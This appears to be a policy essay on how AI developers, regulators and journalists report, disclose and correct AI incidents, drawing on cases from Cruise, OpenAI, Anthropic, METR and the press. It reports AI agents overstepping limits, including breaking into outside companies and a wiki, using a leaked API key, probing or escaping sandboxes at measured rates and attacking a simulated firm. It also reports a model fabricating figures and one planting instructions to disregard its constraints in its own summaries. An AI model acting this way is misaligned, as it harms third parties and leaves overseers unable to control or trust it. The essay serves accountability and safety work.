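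Company D's first report on the dental-supplies firm might look like this:

> **What happened:** An AI agent under test copied customer records from an outside company's database.
> **Start date:** 3 March (known)
> **Detection date:** 22 March (known)
> **People affected:** 600 (estimated)
> **Economic damage:** Unknown
> **Suspected factors:** An open internet connection in the test environment

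A month later, Company D might find that some records were duplicates and that the agent had also reached a second company. It could then update its report by changing the number of people to 571, marking that number as known, and adding the second company. Its first report would still have been honest, and the authority would have had a month to warn other companies about the same test environment.

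Even the dates need careful definitions. Sidhu and colleagues note that the "end date" on the European Commission's form could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template specifies the day the system returned to normal. The Hugging Face intrusion ended on 13 July, but OpenAI's agents kept breaking into the company's own systems afterwards.

Staged reporting also makes it easy for a company to write "unknown" and stop investigating. An authority should therefore ask what the company is doing to fill each gap and when it expects an answer. California lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require regular updates, which seems a mistake for incidents that may take months to understand.

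### What Cruise left out

Under staged reporting, a company can file a report before it has all the facts, but it can't omit facts it already knows. A 2023 case involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, illustrates the distinction.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day and to update the report after ten days. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports.

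The omission in the second report is harder to excuse. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings, Cruise staff planned to show the dragging on video instead of describing it aloud, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. The reviewers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise intended to deceive regulators.

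Cruise paid the following penalties for its reporting failures:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration
- a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation

The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. The loss of trust probably cost Cruise far more. On 24 October 2023, California suspended its permits for driverless cars, citing safety and misrepresentation. The chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, though it cited the cost and growing competition.

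An AI developer could make the same mistake. For example, it might report that an agent reached an outside server but leave out that the agent had downloaded user data. If staff already had the transcript showing the download, an update two weeks later wouldn't make the first report honest.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Under the framework OpenAI published in September, any employee can flag suspected misalignment, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks. OpenAI says it will take up to six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure, and up to 12 for cases that need a minor investigation. The third track, for larger investigations, takes longer and will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties.

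The first two deadlines are fairly short. Twelve business days is a little over two weeks, close to California's limit. OpenAI's reports go to the public. The framework also favours disclosure when a case's importance is uncertain, which would help with an episode like the wiki.

The slower track is a large gap in the framework. The wiki and Hugging Face cases would probably both have fallen under it because they involved third parties. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. It could strengthen the framework by promising to publish a short notice within a fixed time in every case, after warning anyone at risk.

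*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI released six cases with the framework, all involving unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries it would read later, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code on GitHub for leaked API keys, which work like passwords for online services. It used one to look for company earnings, and made up the figures it still couldn't find.

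The model with the summaries could conceivably fall within SB 53's fourth category, if it was trying to get around OpenAI's controls and this materially increased catastrophic risk. The model with the leaked key is not known to have seriously harmed anyone, but it used somebody else's credential. Such a case may be a security incident even if it is also called misalignment, so a developer should check it against both sets of rules.

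OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed the behaviour long after it happened. A promise to publish within six business days does not shorten the delay between an incident and its discovery.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework has explicit disclosure standards. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, before OpenAI's new framework came out. About half clearly described a process for responding to incidents. The policies they summarise mostly concern monitoring and ways for users, researchers or staff to alert the company, and none of the summaries includes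 a deadline for telling the public. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its own incidents, but that record does not give outsiders a rule to hold the company to.

### Do penalties encourage concealment?

Companies have less reason to report an incident if the report itself leads to punishment. Suppose a regulator fines a company F for an incident, and adds an extra penalty K if the company hid it. If p is the chance that the hidden incident comes to light, hiding is cheaper on average when

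p × (F + K) < F

If the fine for an incident (F) is $2 million and the additional penalty for concealing it (K) is $8 million, hiding the incident pays when the chance of discovery is below 20%. If the regulator doubles the fine to $4 million, that threshold rises to about 33%. If it instead keeps the fine at $2 million and raises the concealment penalty to $38 million, the threshold falls to 5%. Tougher penalties can therefore encourage or discourage honesty, depending on whether they punish concealment or the incident itself.

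This leaves out reputation, conscience and the risk of prison, but the basic point still holds. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of AI training in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026). In the model, penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can favour cheating that it misses, while rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible can help. Companies don't learn in the same way, so this is only an analogy.

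There is evidence that companies hide breaches. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while federal regulators were already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. It later paid $148 million to settle with the American states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstruction. The investigation gave Uber a strong reason to hide the second breach, though one case can't show how common such concealment is.

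In a 2018 study of American companies, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that the company had withheld, compared with about 0.7% when companies disclosed attacks themselves. They concluded that managers tend to withhold the worse attacks. This supports the claim that companies conceal incidents, but it doesn't show that fines are the reason, since managers may fear investors and customers more.

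The best evidence for reducing punishment comes from aviation. In 2001 Denmark required pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems, promised them confidentiality and immunity in most cases, and kept penalties for failing to report. Denmark's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. This is a fairer comparison, because much of the overall increase came from kinds of problems that staff hadn't reported before. Publicity and the new legal duty may also account for some of the increase.

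### Near misses and safe harbours

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its definition of an incident. There is a strong case for collecting them because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but United had warned only its own pilots.

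The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the programme in 1976. It removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Neither protection applies to accidents or crimes.

A similar system for AI could send reports to a body with no power to fine developers. Few countries seem ready for this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

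Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain than in aviation. Thousands of crews might have made the same mistake in the same aircraft, but only a handful of companies run thousands of agents on an unreleased model. Readers of a report on the Hugging Face attack would have recognized OpenAI even with its name removed. The body could still publish general lessons, such as how agents had turned read-only web access into a way to post messages.

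A safe harbour goes further and protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly. NIS2 has a modest version, under which notifying doesn't by itself increase a company's liability. A broader one for AI could let a developer run reckless tests and then gain immunity by reporting promptly. Lawmakers could limit that risk by protecting only full reports of near misses, leaving victims free to sue, and requiring evidence that the developer's fix worked. Hochberg recommends that developers report both their fixes and independent checks of the results, since misbehaviour that no longer triggers a monitor may only be better hidden.

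### Employees who speak up

Employees can make concealment much riskier by telling someone outside the company. According to Nolan, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. That denial doesn't cover executives, but the claim about them is still an allegation.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety, lists retaliation as misconduct, and tells staff to report a concern even when they aren't sure it qualifies. Under the September framework, an employee who thinks the company has wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership. An appeal may correct a review team's honest mistake, but it is little help if senior leaders themselves want to keep the incident quiet.

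SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they go to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and only if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the developer has broken the Act. An engineer who reported the wiki might not have met either condition, although California's general whistleblower law could still have applied if the engineer suspected some other violation. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting anyone at a developer who reports an incident in good faith, even if the incident doesn't meet the legal definition.

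## What to publish, withhold and correct

Reports developers send to authorities mostly stay confidential, so the public depends on what companies choose to publish. Computer security has a well-established custom for deciding who hears about a flaw first and how long everyone else waits, and this custom partly works for AI incidents.

### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the company that can fix it. The company acknowledges the report, works out how serious the flaw is and repairs it. The details then become public, so customers know to install the fix and other engineers can avoid the same mistake.

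Finders usually set a deadline, because a company could otherwise put off the repair indefinitely. The best-known limit is 90 days, which is set by custom rather than law. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted it in 2014. If the company hasn't fixed the flaw by then, Project Zero publishes anyway. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and companies, normally allows 45 days.

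There are good reasons to shorten or extend the limit. Project Zero allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, since secrecy then mostly keeps victims from protecting themselves. It allows up to 14 extra days if a fix is nearly ready. When a company fixes a flaw on time, the team usually holds back the technical details for another 30 days while customers install the update. Flaws that affect many companies can take much longer. Google's researchers told chipmakers about the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown in June 2017, and the public heard about them in January 2018.

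An independent researcher found a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that exposed unpublished data, some of it from sensitive models. The researcher told METR privately, and METR took the service offline, paid a reward and later described the bug in a public account of its security incidents (METR, 2026). The account includes the embarrassing detail that METR had already taken the service down once during an attack, then restored it without noticing the bug.

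A breach calls for a faster timetable, because victims may still be losing data. According to Al-Sakran (2026), in *August 2026 Security Vulnerability*, a customer of Metabase, which makes data-analysis software, reported a suspicious new access key on 3 August 2026. Cypress, an affected customer, says that Metabase notified it on 6 August and gave it logs of the attacker's activity. Metabase published its explanation of the attack on 27 August, which was soon enough for the public, although customers needed the warning within days.

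### When the flaw is a behaviour

It also makes sense for AI to warn the people at risk first, then publish what others can learn from. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models have no clear line between a working state and a compromised one. A software flaw is usually either present or fixed, while a model may misbehave in only some of its runs.

Anthropic measured one such behaviour with simulated tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. A developer can lower a rate like this by training a new model, but it can't send customers a patch that removes the behaviour from the old one.

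A behaviour can also be hard to reproduce. If it appears in 5% of runs, a developer that repeats the task 20 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.95²⁰), and needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The finder should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. Longpre and colleagues add that customers often can't tell which version of an online service they are using, so the system may have changed before anyone tries to confirm the report.

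When there is no patch to wait for, a 90-day limit has no obvious purpose beyond giving the developer time to investigate. The developer can still publish ways to reduce the risk. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may be false. It also asks them to check that each task can be solved. Other developers could adopt both measures immediately, without training a new model.

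A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other developers' models, so someone who reports it to only one company may leave the others exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors.

The summer's incidents show why they should. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. It later used details OpenAI had published to build a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated company. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating, and that version attacked the company in 38% of runs. That result gives other developers a specific danger to look for in their own training.

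### FLARE-AI's reporting form

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and a researcher who found a flaw affecting several companies had to fill in a different form for each.

FLARE-AI, which the group designed after consulting 49 experts, would replace this with a single form. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system blocks the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing the material can be illegal even as evidence. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear.

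Six fields are compulsory, and the full form has up to 30. An invented report about Company D's agent might include these:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | A contact address |
| System | Company D's agent, version 4, used through its programming interface |
| Type of flaw | Uses credentials without permission |
| Description | While repairing a web page, the agent found a password in a file and used it to open the payroll system |
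| Impact | Loss of privacy for employees |
| Date and time | 12 May, 14:20 UTC |
| Steps to reproduce (optional) | Instructions attached. The agent used the password in 6 of 40 runs |
| Evidence (optional) | Transcript, with the password removed |
| Disclosure plans (optional) | Not yet public. The reporter intends to publish within 90 days |

The last field records whether a flaw is already public. Organisations that handle reports told the researchers that they need this information, but of the existing forms, only CERT's and Google's included the question.

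The person can download the finished report or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. By default the system keeps no central copy, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers looking for unfixed flaws.

FLARE-AI should save people time, though Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form can't make a developer reply, and its automatic routing works best when the reporter knows which model is involved. The researchers who found agents on the German wiki had to work that out themselves, and would have needed a coordinator such as CERT to approach several companies on their behalf.

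### Anthropic's disclosure, by date

Anthropic followed the usual order after its models broke into three organisations, though it left some gaps:

- 23 July 2026: Anthropic starts searching its transcripts and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations.
- 24 July: It identifies the three incidents.
- 27 July: It notifies its contractor, Irregular, and contacts the three organisations, but reaches only two.
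- 30 July: It publishes an account and promises to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week.
- 31 August: It publishes an update that blames the models' behaviour as well as poor security.
- 9 September: Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and links to the transcript.

Publishing an account a week after starting a search is fast. The three days between finding the incidents and contacting the victims are harder to judge. They included a weekend, and Anthropic may have needed time to work out whom to call. But its models had taken credentials from organisations that didn't know about it, and those organisations could have changed their passwords sooner if they had been told earlier.

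If Anthropic first released the transcript on 9 September, it was almost five weeks late. The 31 August update also still referred to three incidents, although Anthropic had come across the transcripts containing the fourth sometime that month. The company may have been waiting until it had warned the victim, which would be a good reason, or it may not have finished checking. It could settle the question by publishing the date it recognised the incident.

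### The breach OpenAI didn't announce

In 2023, a hacker got into an online forum for OpenAI employees and gained access to internal secrets. The company told its staff but not the public, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The newspaper reported that executives had not made it public because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual with no links to a foreign government. They hadn't told the FBI either.

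The case for going public was weaker than in Anthropic's incidents, because OpenAI was the victim and nobody outside the company had to protect themselves, for example by changing a password. But the attribution to a hacker acting alone could have been wrong. If a government had been behind the attack, nobody outside the company would have known to investigate. OpenAI could have informed the authorities and published a few sentences about the attack without revealing the stolen secrets.

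### Good reasons to withhold

Developers mostly give four reasons for leaving something out. Each can be legitimate, but each covers only certain facts and most of them expire.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the developer can usually still publish | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' identity | Names, and details that would reveal them | The type of organisation and what the agent took | When the victim agrees or goes public |
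| Live vulnerability | Instructions for exploiting the flaw | That the flaw exists, and how customers can protect themselves | Once customers have had time to install a fix |
| Trade secrets | Model designs and training methods | What the agents did and which safeguards were on | When the information is public or no longer valuable |
| Litigation | Lawyers' advice, and opinions about fault | Dates and facts that the other side will obtain anyway | Usually when the case ends, though legal advice can stay confidential |

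Anthropic said in July that it was withholding the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations. This is a strong reason, since a transcript of a break-in may contain the victim's passwords and customer data. It is less clear that this reason justified withholding the name of the malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded to PyPI. The security company Corgea noted that the name was missing, and other companies could have searched their own logs for it. Anthropic may have feared that the name would lead people to the victim, but Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, reports that a member of the Swarmchasers volunteer group correctly identified the package as "mlflow-ui", apparently in early August.

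Keeping a victim anonymous can also cast suspicion on similar companies. Anthropic said that one victim was a security company with a malware scanner. The next day, the security company StepSecurity told readers that it was not the victim and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic Incident*).

A developer can publish an account of an incident even under the threat of a lawsuit. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, three weeks after 15 attorneys general told it to preserve evidence.

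Companies also withhold details on the grounds that an investigation is still under way, which is reasonable if they do so consistently. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still trying to understand what had happened. Yet OpenAI had published a confident explanation of the agents' motives two days earlier.

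### Spotting a convenient omission

A reader can first check whether the stated reason for withholding information covers the missing fact. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a letter of 10 August that Anthropic hadn't released the logs of its incidents. Anthropic replied on 24 August, but Casar (2026) wrote back that it had left most of his questions at least partly unanswered. One of these was whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. The letter gives only Casar's side, and silence doesn't mean the answer was yes. But a yes or no wouldn't have identified a victim or exposed a vulnerability, so protecting the victims can't explain the omission.

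Readers should also be wary when a company withholds evidence but publishes a reassuring conclusion based on it. In August, Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the three incidents. He objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. In September, Anthropic published tests that partly supported the claim. The filters that screen its products for hacking would have blocked all three attacks. A separate safeguard in its coding tool would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, a difference that was missing from the August assurance.

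A redaction statement makes these judgements easier. It should state why each cut was made, roughly how much is missing, whether the cuts affect the conclusions, and who outside the company has read the full text. METR does a small version of this in the account of its own breaches. It doesn't show readers what was changed, but it discloses that AI companies saw the text before publication and that their comments led to minor changes in wording.

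In one of its risk reports, Anthropic states that technical employees can read the redacted passages, that some outside reviewers will also be able to, and that it will ask reviewers whether the cuts are appropriate. This process is most useful if the company publishes the reviewers' objections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which Anthropic published objections from a Claude model. Claude objected that Anthropic had cut an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that a less detailed version could have stayed in. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and this one spent only 24 minutes on the review. Still, readers learned from the objection that something important was missing, which they could not have learned from a redaction mark alone.

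### Correcting a published account

A company that publishes quickly will sometimes be wrong, so it has a duty to correct its mistakes. Microsoft failed to do this promptly after the 2023 breach of senior American officials' email. The hackers, whom it called Storm-0558, had forged login credentials with a stolen Microsoft signing key. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation: a system crash in 2021 had left a copy of the key in a diagnostic file, and the file had ended up in a less secure part of the network, where the hackers could have found it.

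Microsoft never found a file of this kind that contained the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft admitted to the board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about Microsoft's plans. The error stood for six months, during which customers could reasonably have believed that the company had found and fixed the weakness, when nobody knew how the hackers had obtained the key.

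Offering a tentative explanation in September was defensible. Leaving it up after November was not.

Anthropic took 41 days to withdraw its July claim about what its models had believed. In its 31 August update, it had already listed questions it couldn't answer, including whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real. The September withdrawal was plainly worded and came much sooner than Microsoft's correction.

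Small corrections need the same clarity. On 3 August, Anthropic added a note to its July post saying it had corrected the name of the test involved in the Hugging Face attack. The note gave neither the old name nor the new one, so people who had quoted the post couldn't tell from it what to change. A 10 September note was better because it gave both the old and new versions of each fact: PyPI had removed the malicious package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the internal research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

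If Company D learned that its agent had reached a second victim, a good correction might read:

> **Correction, 22 April:** On 24 March we said that our agent had broken into one company, but it had broken into two. We missed the second because we searched only the agent's transcript. We found it in our network logs on 20 April and told the company that day. On 24 March we also said that no other organisation was at risk, and we withdraw that statement. We are still checking 14 other runs and will publish the result by 6 May.

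Company D should put the correction at the top of the original statement as well as in any new post, because people will keep finding and linking to the old page. It should also send the correction to the authorities and journalists who relied on the first version.

Readers should check corrections as carefully as the original claims, especially corrections that favour the company. Both of Anthropic's changes on 10 September made the incidents look less serious. PyPI's records could confirm how long the package was available, but outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of how many systems its research model entered, because the company hasn't published that transcript.

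## How journalists should verify and word a story

Most people learn about an AI incident from a news story, or from another outlet's summary of that story, and never read the developer's disclosure or its corrections. A reporter's mistake can therefore spread widely before anyone fixes it.

### The working rules

The large news agencies publish rules for checking claims, and most of these rules apply unchanged to AI incidents. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells reporters to prefer named sources, to cross-check what they hear, and to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. Reuters publishes news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when that source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and the reporter needs special authorisation. An older edition of the handbook, Reuters (2015), says, "Anonymous sources are the weakest sources." Reporters should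 try to disprove a story as well as prove it.

The Associated Press wants the attribution in the same sentence as the information. It accepts anonymous sources for facts but not for opinions, and only when the reporter can't get the facts any other way.

A reporter could truthfully call both the OpenAI engineer who handled the alert of 27 June and a colleague who only heard about it "a person familiar with the matter", but only the engineer has direct knowledge of it. She therefore needs to ask each source how they know. Asking the model is no substitute, because a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol has no memory of what other copies did at Hugging Face. Its answer would come from published reports or guesswork.

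Documents are usually better evidence than later interviews. A ticket written during an incident records what staff thought at the time, before weeks of bad publicity could affect what they remember. But anyone can fake a leaked transcript, so a reporter should check it against a server log or a second source.

Outside experts are most useful when the reporter shows them the evidence. An expert who hears only a summary can judge whether the reported attack is possible, but not whether it happened.

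Journalists should then send the company each specific claim, give it enough time to check and reply, and include its answer in the story. Reuters tells its journalists to correct a story promptly and clearly if it turns out to be wrong, and the 2015 handbook forbids burying the correction in a later story.

### Reuters and the German wiki

Seetharaman and Satter followed most of these rules in their 4 September story about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. The edits and server logs were public, so others could check what the agents had done. Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, reviewed some of the messages for Reuters, and a security researcher at King's College London gave an opinion on the agents' tampering with the site.

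The story also cites "two people familiar with the matter" for the claim that OpenAI's agents took over the site. These sources made the attribution to OpenAI stronger than it would have been with the researchers' outside evidence alone.

The evidence about what OpenAI knew was weaker. The same two people said that officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. Reuters doesn't say where any of these people worked, how they knew, or whether the two groups overlapped, so readers can't assume there were six sources. More detail would have helped readers but might have exposed the sources to their employer.

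Reporters could partly check the story against the public logs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network first appeared on 21 June, and the activity looked like a person browsing the wiki. This is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI had found the wiki almost eleven weeks before the story, but it doesn't show that executives knew or that anyone decided to keep the matter secret. Reuters wrote that the researchers had observed visits by "OpenAI employees", but a log records a network address, so "someone on OpenAI's network" would have been more accurate.

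Reuters reported that OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident and said that the company had disclosed the relevant incidents. Neither statement contradicts the claim that officials had known about the wiki for weeks. This isn't an admission, but the reporters could have told readers plainly which claim the company had left unanswered. Reuters did so in its follow-up, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), which reports that OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

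Some of the story's wording was less precise than its reporting. The story calls the agents "rogue" and refers to OpenAI's "failure to disclose" the episode. Reuters advises against "fail" in its own standards because the word can imply an editorial judgement. It could have conveyed the same fact by writing "OpenAI did not make the incident public".

### Should OpenAI have seen the report first?

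OpenAI complained that Reuters and the researchers had declined to let it read the report before publication, and said it therefore couldn't respond meaningfully.

Reporters have good reasons to refuse when a company asks to see the findings before publication. Reuters doesn't let the people it writes about vet its stories, since they could press for changes. A company that sees the findings early can publish its own version first, with the explanation it prefers, and can use details in the text to identify reporters' sources. In this case, the report also belonged to the researchers, who had shared it with Reuters as an exclusive.

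However, Reuters' rule covers its own stories, scripts and images. It doesn't forbid a reporter from showing a company somebody else's data. The researchers were inferring from outside the company that the agents were OpenAI's, and only OpenAI could check this against records of its own tests. If another company's agents had been using the same cloud service, OpenAI might have been able to prove it before Reuters named the wrong developer.

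Reuters reported that OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" after analysing the material on Thursday, the day before publication. It doesn't say what the material was or how long the company had it. Seeing some material in advance weakens OpenAI's complaint, although a selection of messages is not the same as the full findings.

A reporter in this position could send the company her specific claims, with the account names, times and network addresses, and give it a day or two to reply. She would withhold her draft and anything that might identify a source. If the company used the time to brief a friendlier journalist, she could publish early. The main activity on the wiki had ended in June, so a short delay would have put nobody in danger.

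Reuters was right not to share its story before publication. Withholding the researchers' evidence is harder to defend. OpenAI confirmed the main finding the next day, but Reuters couldn't have known that it would.

### Three stories that went wrong

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips about the size of a grain of rice on server parts made by the American company Supermicro. It said the chips had reached Apple and Amazon, among others. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the story.

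Bloomberg said it had conducted more than 100 interviews and had 17 sources. But the 17 covered several claims, and some of the most important claims had only one source each. According to South China Morning Post's *Bloomberg’s report of China hacking comes in for a new round*, the description of chips embedded inside a circuit board came from one person who had seen pictures, and the claim that Amazon had given investigators access to sabotaged hardware came from one US official.

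Joe Fitzpatrick, an expert named in the story, later said it didn't make sense to him. He recognised the technical details as ones he had given the reporter when explaining how such an attack might work in theory. Bloomberg also had no photograph of the chip and put a picture of a generic one on the magazine's cover, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pressure increases on Bloomberg to verify its China hack story* (2018).

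A vague denial is weak evidence, but these denials were detailed, and Apple repeated its own in a letter to Congress, where a deliberate falsehood could have had serious consequences. In December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards, including the type in the story, and found no malicious hardware. This helps Supermicro's case somewhat, but the company had hired the firm and, as Fortune (2018) noted, did not release the report. Testing a sample also can't rule out a chip on an untested board.

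Bloomberg never retracted the story, and in February 2021 it published a sequel. *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) criticised the sequel for relying heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources. No chip had been shown publicly by then. Some kind of spying may have taken place, but Bloomberg lacked the most important check on a claim about hardware, which was a chip, or at least a document or photograph of one, that outside engineers could examine.

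The second failure began with an accurate quotation. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference that a drone trained in simulation had killed its operator for getting in the way of its mission. He said that after the Air Force trained the drone not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a summary, and DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) describes the media frenzy that followed.

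No such test had taken place. On 2 June, the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The explanation emerged when the technology site Motherboard asked the society for comment, Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reports.

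Hamilton was a named source with the right job, so the story would have passed a simple sourcing test. But reporters also needed to ask the Air Force when and where the simulation had run, and to request some record of it. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* shows how hard it is to correct a story fully after publication. The site rewrote its headline and put an update at the top, but the page's web address still contains the original false claim.

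In the third case, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security released a working paper in 2025 on some 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment. The paper attributed about 80% of the attacks to groups that used AI. Security researchers who track these groups, among them Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, objected that it gave no good evidence for this, and MIT took the paper down that autumn.

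Anyone repeating the figure should have asked how the authors knew that an attack had used AI. Suppose a gang carries out 100 attacks and uses a chatbot to write one email for one of them. Counting by gang would attribute all 100 attacks to AI users, even though only one attack used AI. The university's name probably reassured people, but working papers usually haven't been peer reviewed, and one of the partners sold products for managing cyber risk. A call to a ransomware investigator would probably have stopped the story.

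### How wording drifts

Reporters can also introduce errors while summarising a true account. On 31 July, Fortune published Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. The headline attributes the claim of a breakout to Anthropic, but Anthropic had written that its models reached the internet "via an open path" and that none had deliberately tried to escape. The article is worded much more carefully than its headline. Editors often write the headlines, so a reporter who has worded a story carefully should ask to see the headline before publication.

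Fortune published a second story that morning, with a plainer headline. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, also wrote that the models "broke out", and made three smaller changes to Anthropic's account:

| Anthropic's account | Fortune's version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins | None of the affected organisations had noticed | Adds a claim about a third organisation that Anthropic was still trying to reach |
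| A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left internet access on | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Moves the blame to the contractor |
| Claude "believed" that what it first met was part of the simulation | Claude broke into real systems in each incident while believing it was still in the simulation | Stretches the belief to cover the break-ins themselves, though Anthropic wrote that one model came to recognise its target as real and carried on |

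The second and third changes favour Anthropic. A reporter who relies on a company's statement can end up describing the company more favourably than the statement does.

The wiki story changed further in retelling. Reuters had described DseWiki as accepting edits "along the lines of Wikipedia". Six days later, Forlini (2026), in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, wrote that according to Reuters the agents had "hacked a German Wikipedia page". DseWiki isn't part of Wikipedia, and Reuters had presented "hacking" as one researcher's view, which OpenAI disputed. Forlini also wrote that OpenAI had confirmed it knew about the episode "and did not report it". The European Commission had already confirmed receiving a report from the company, so "did not make it public" would have been correct.

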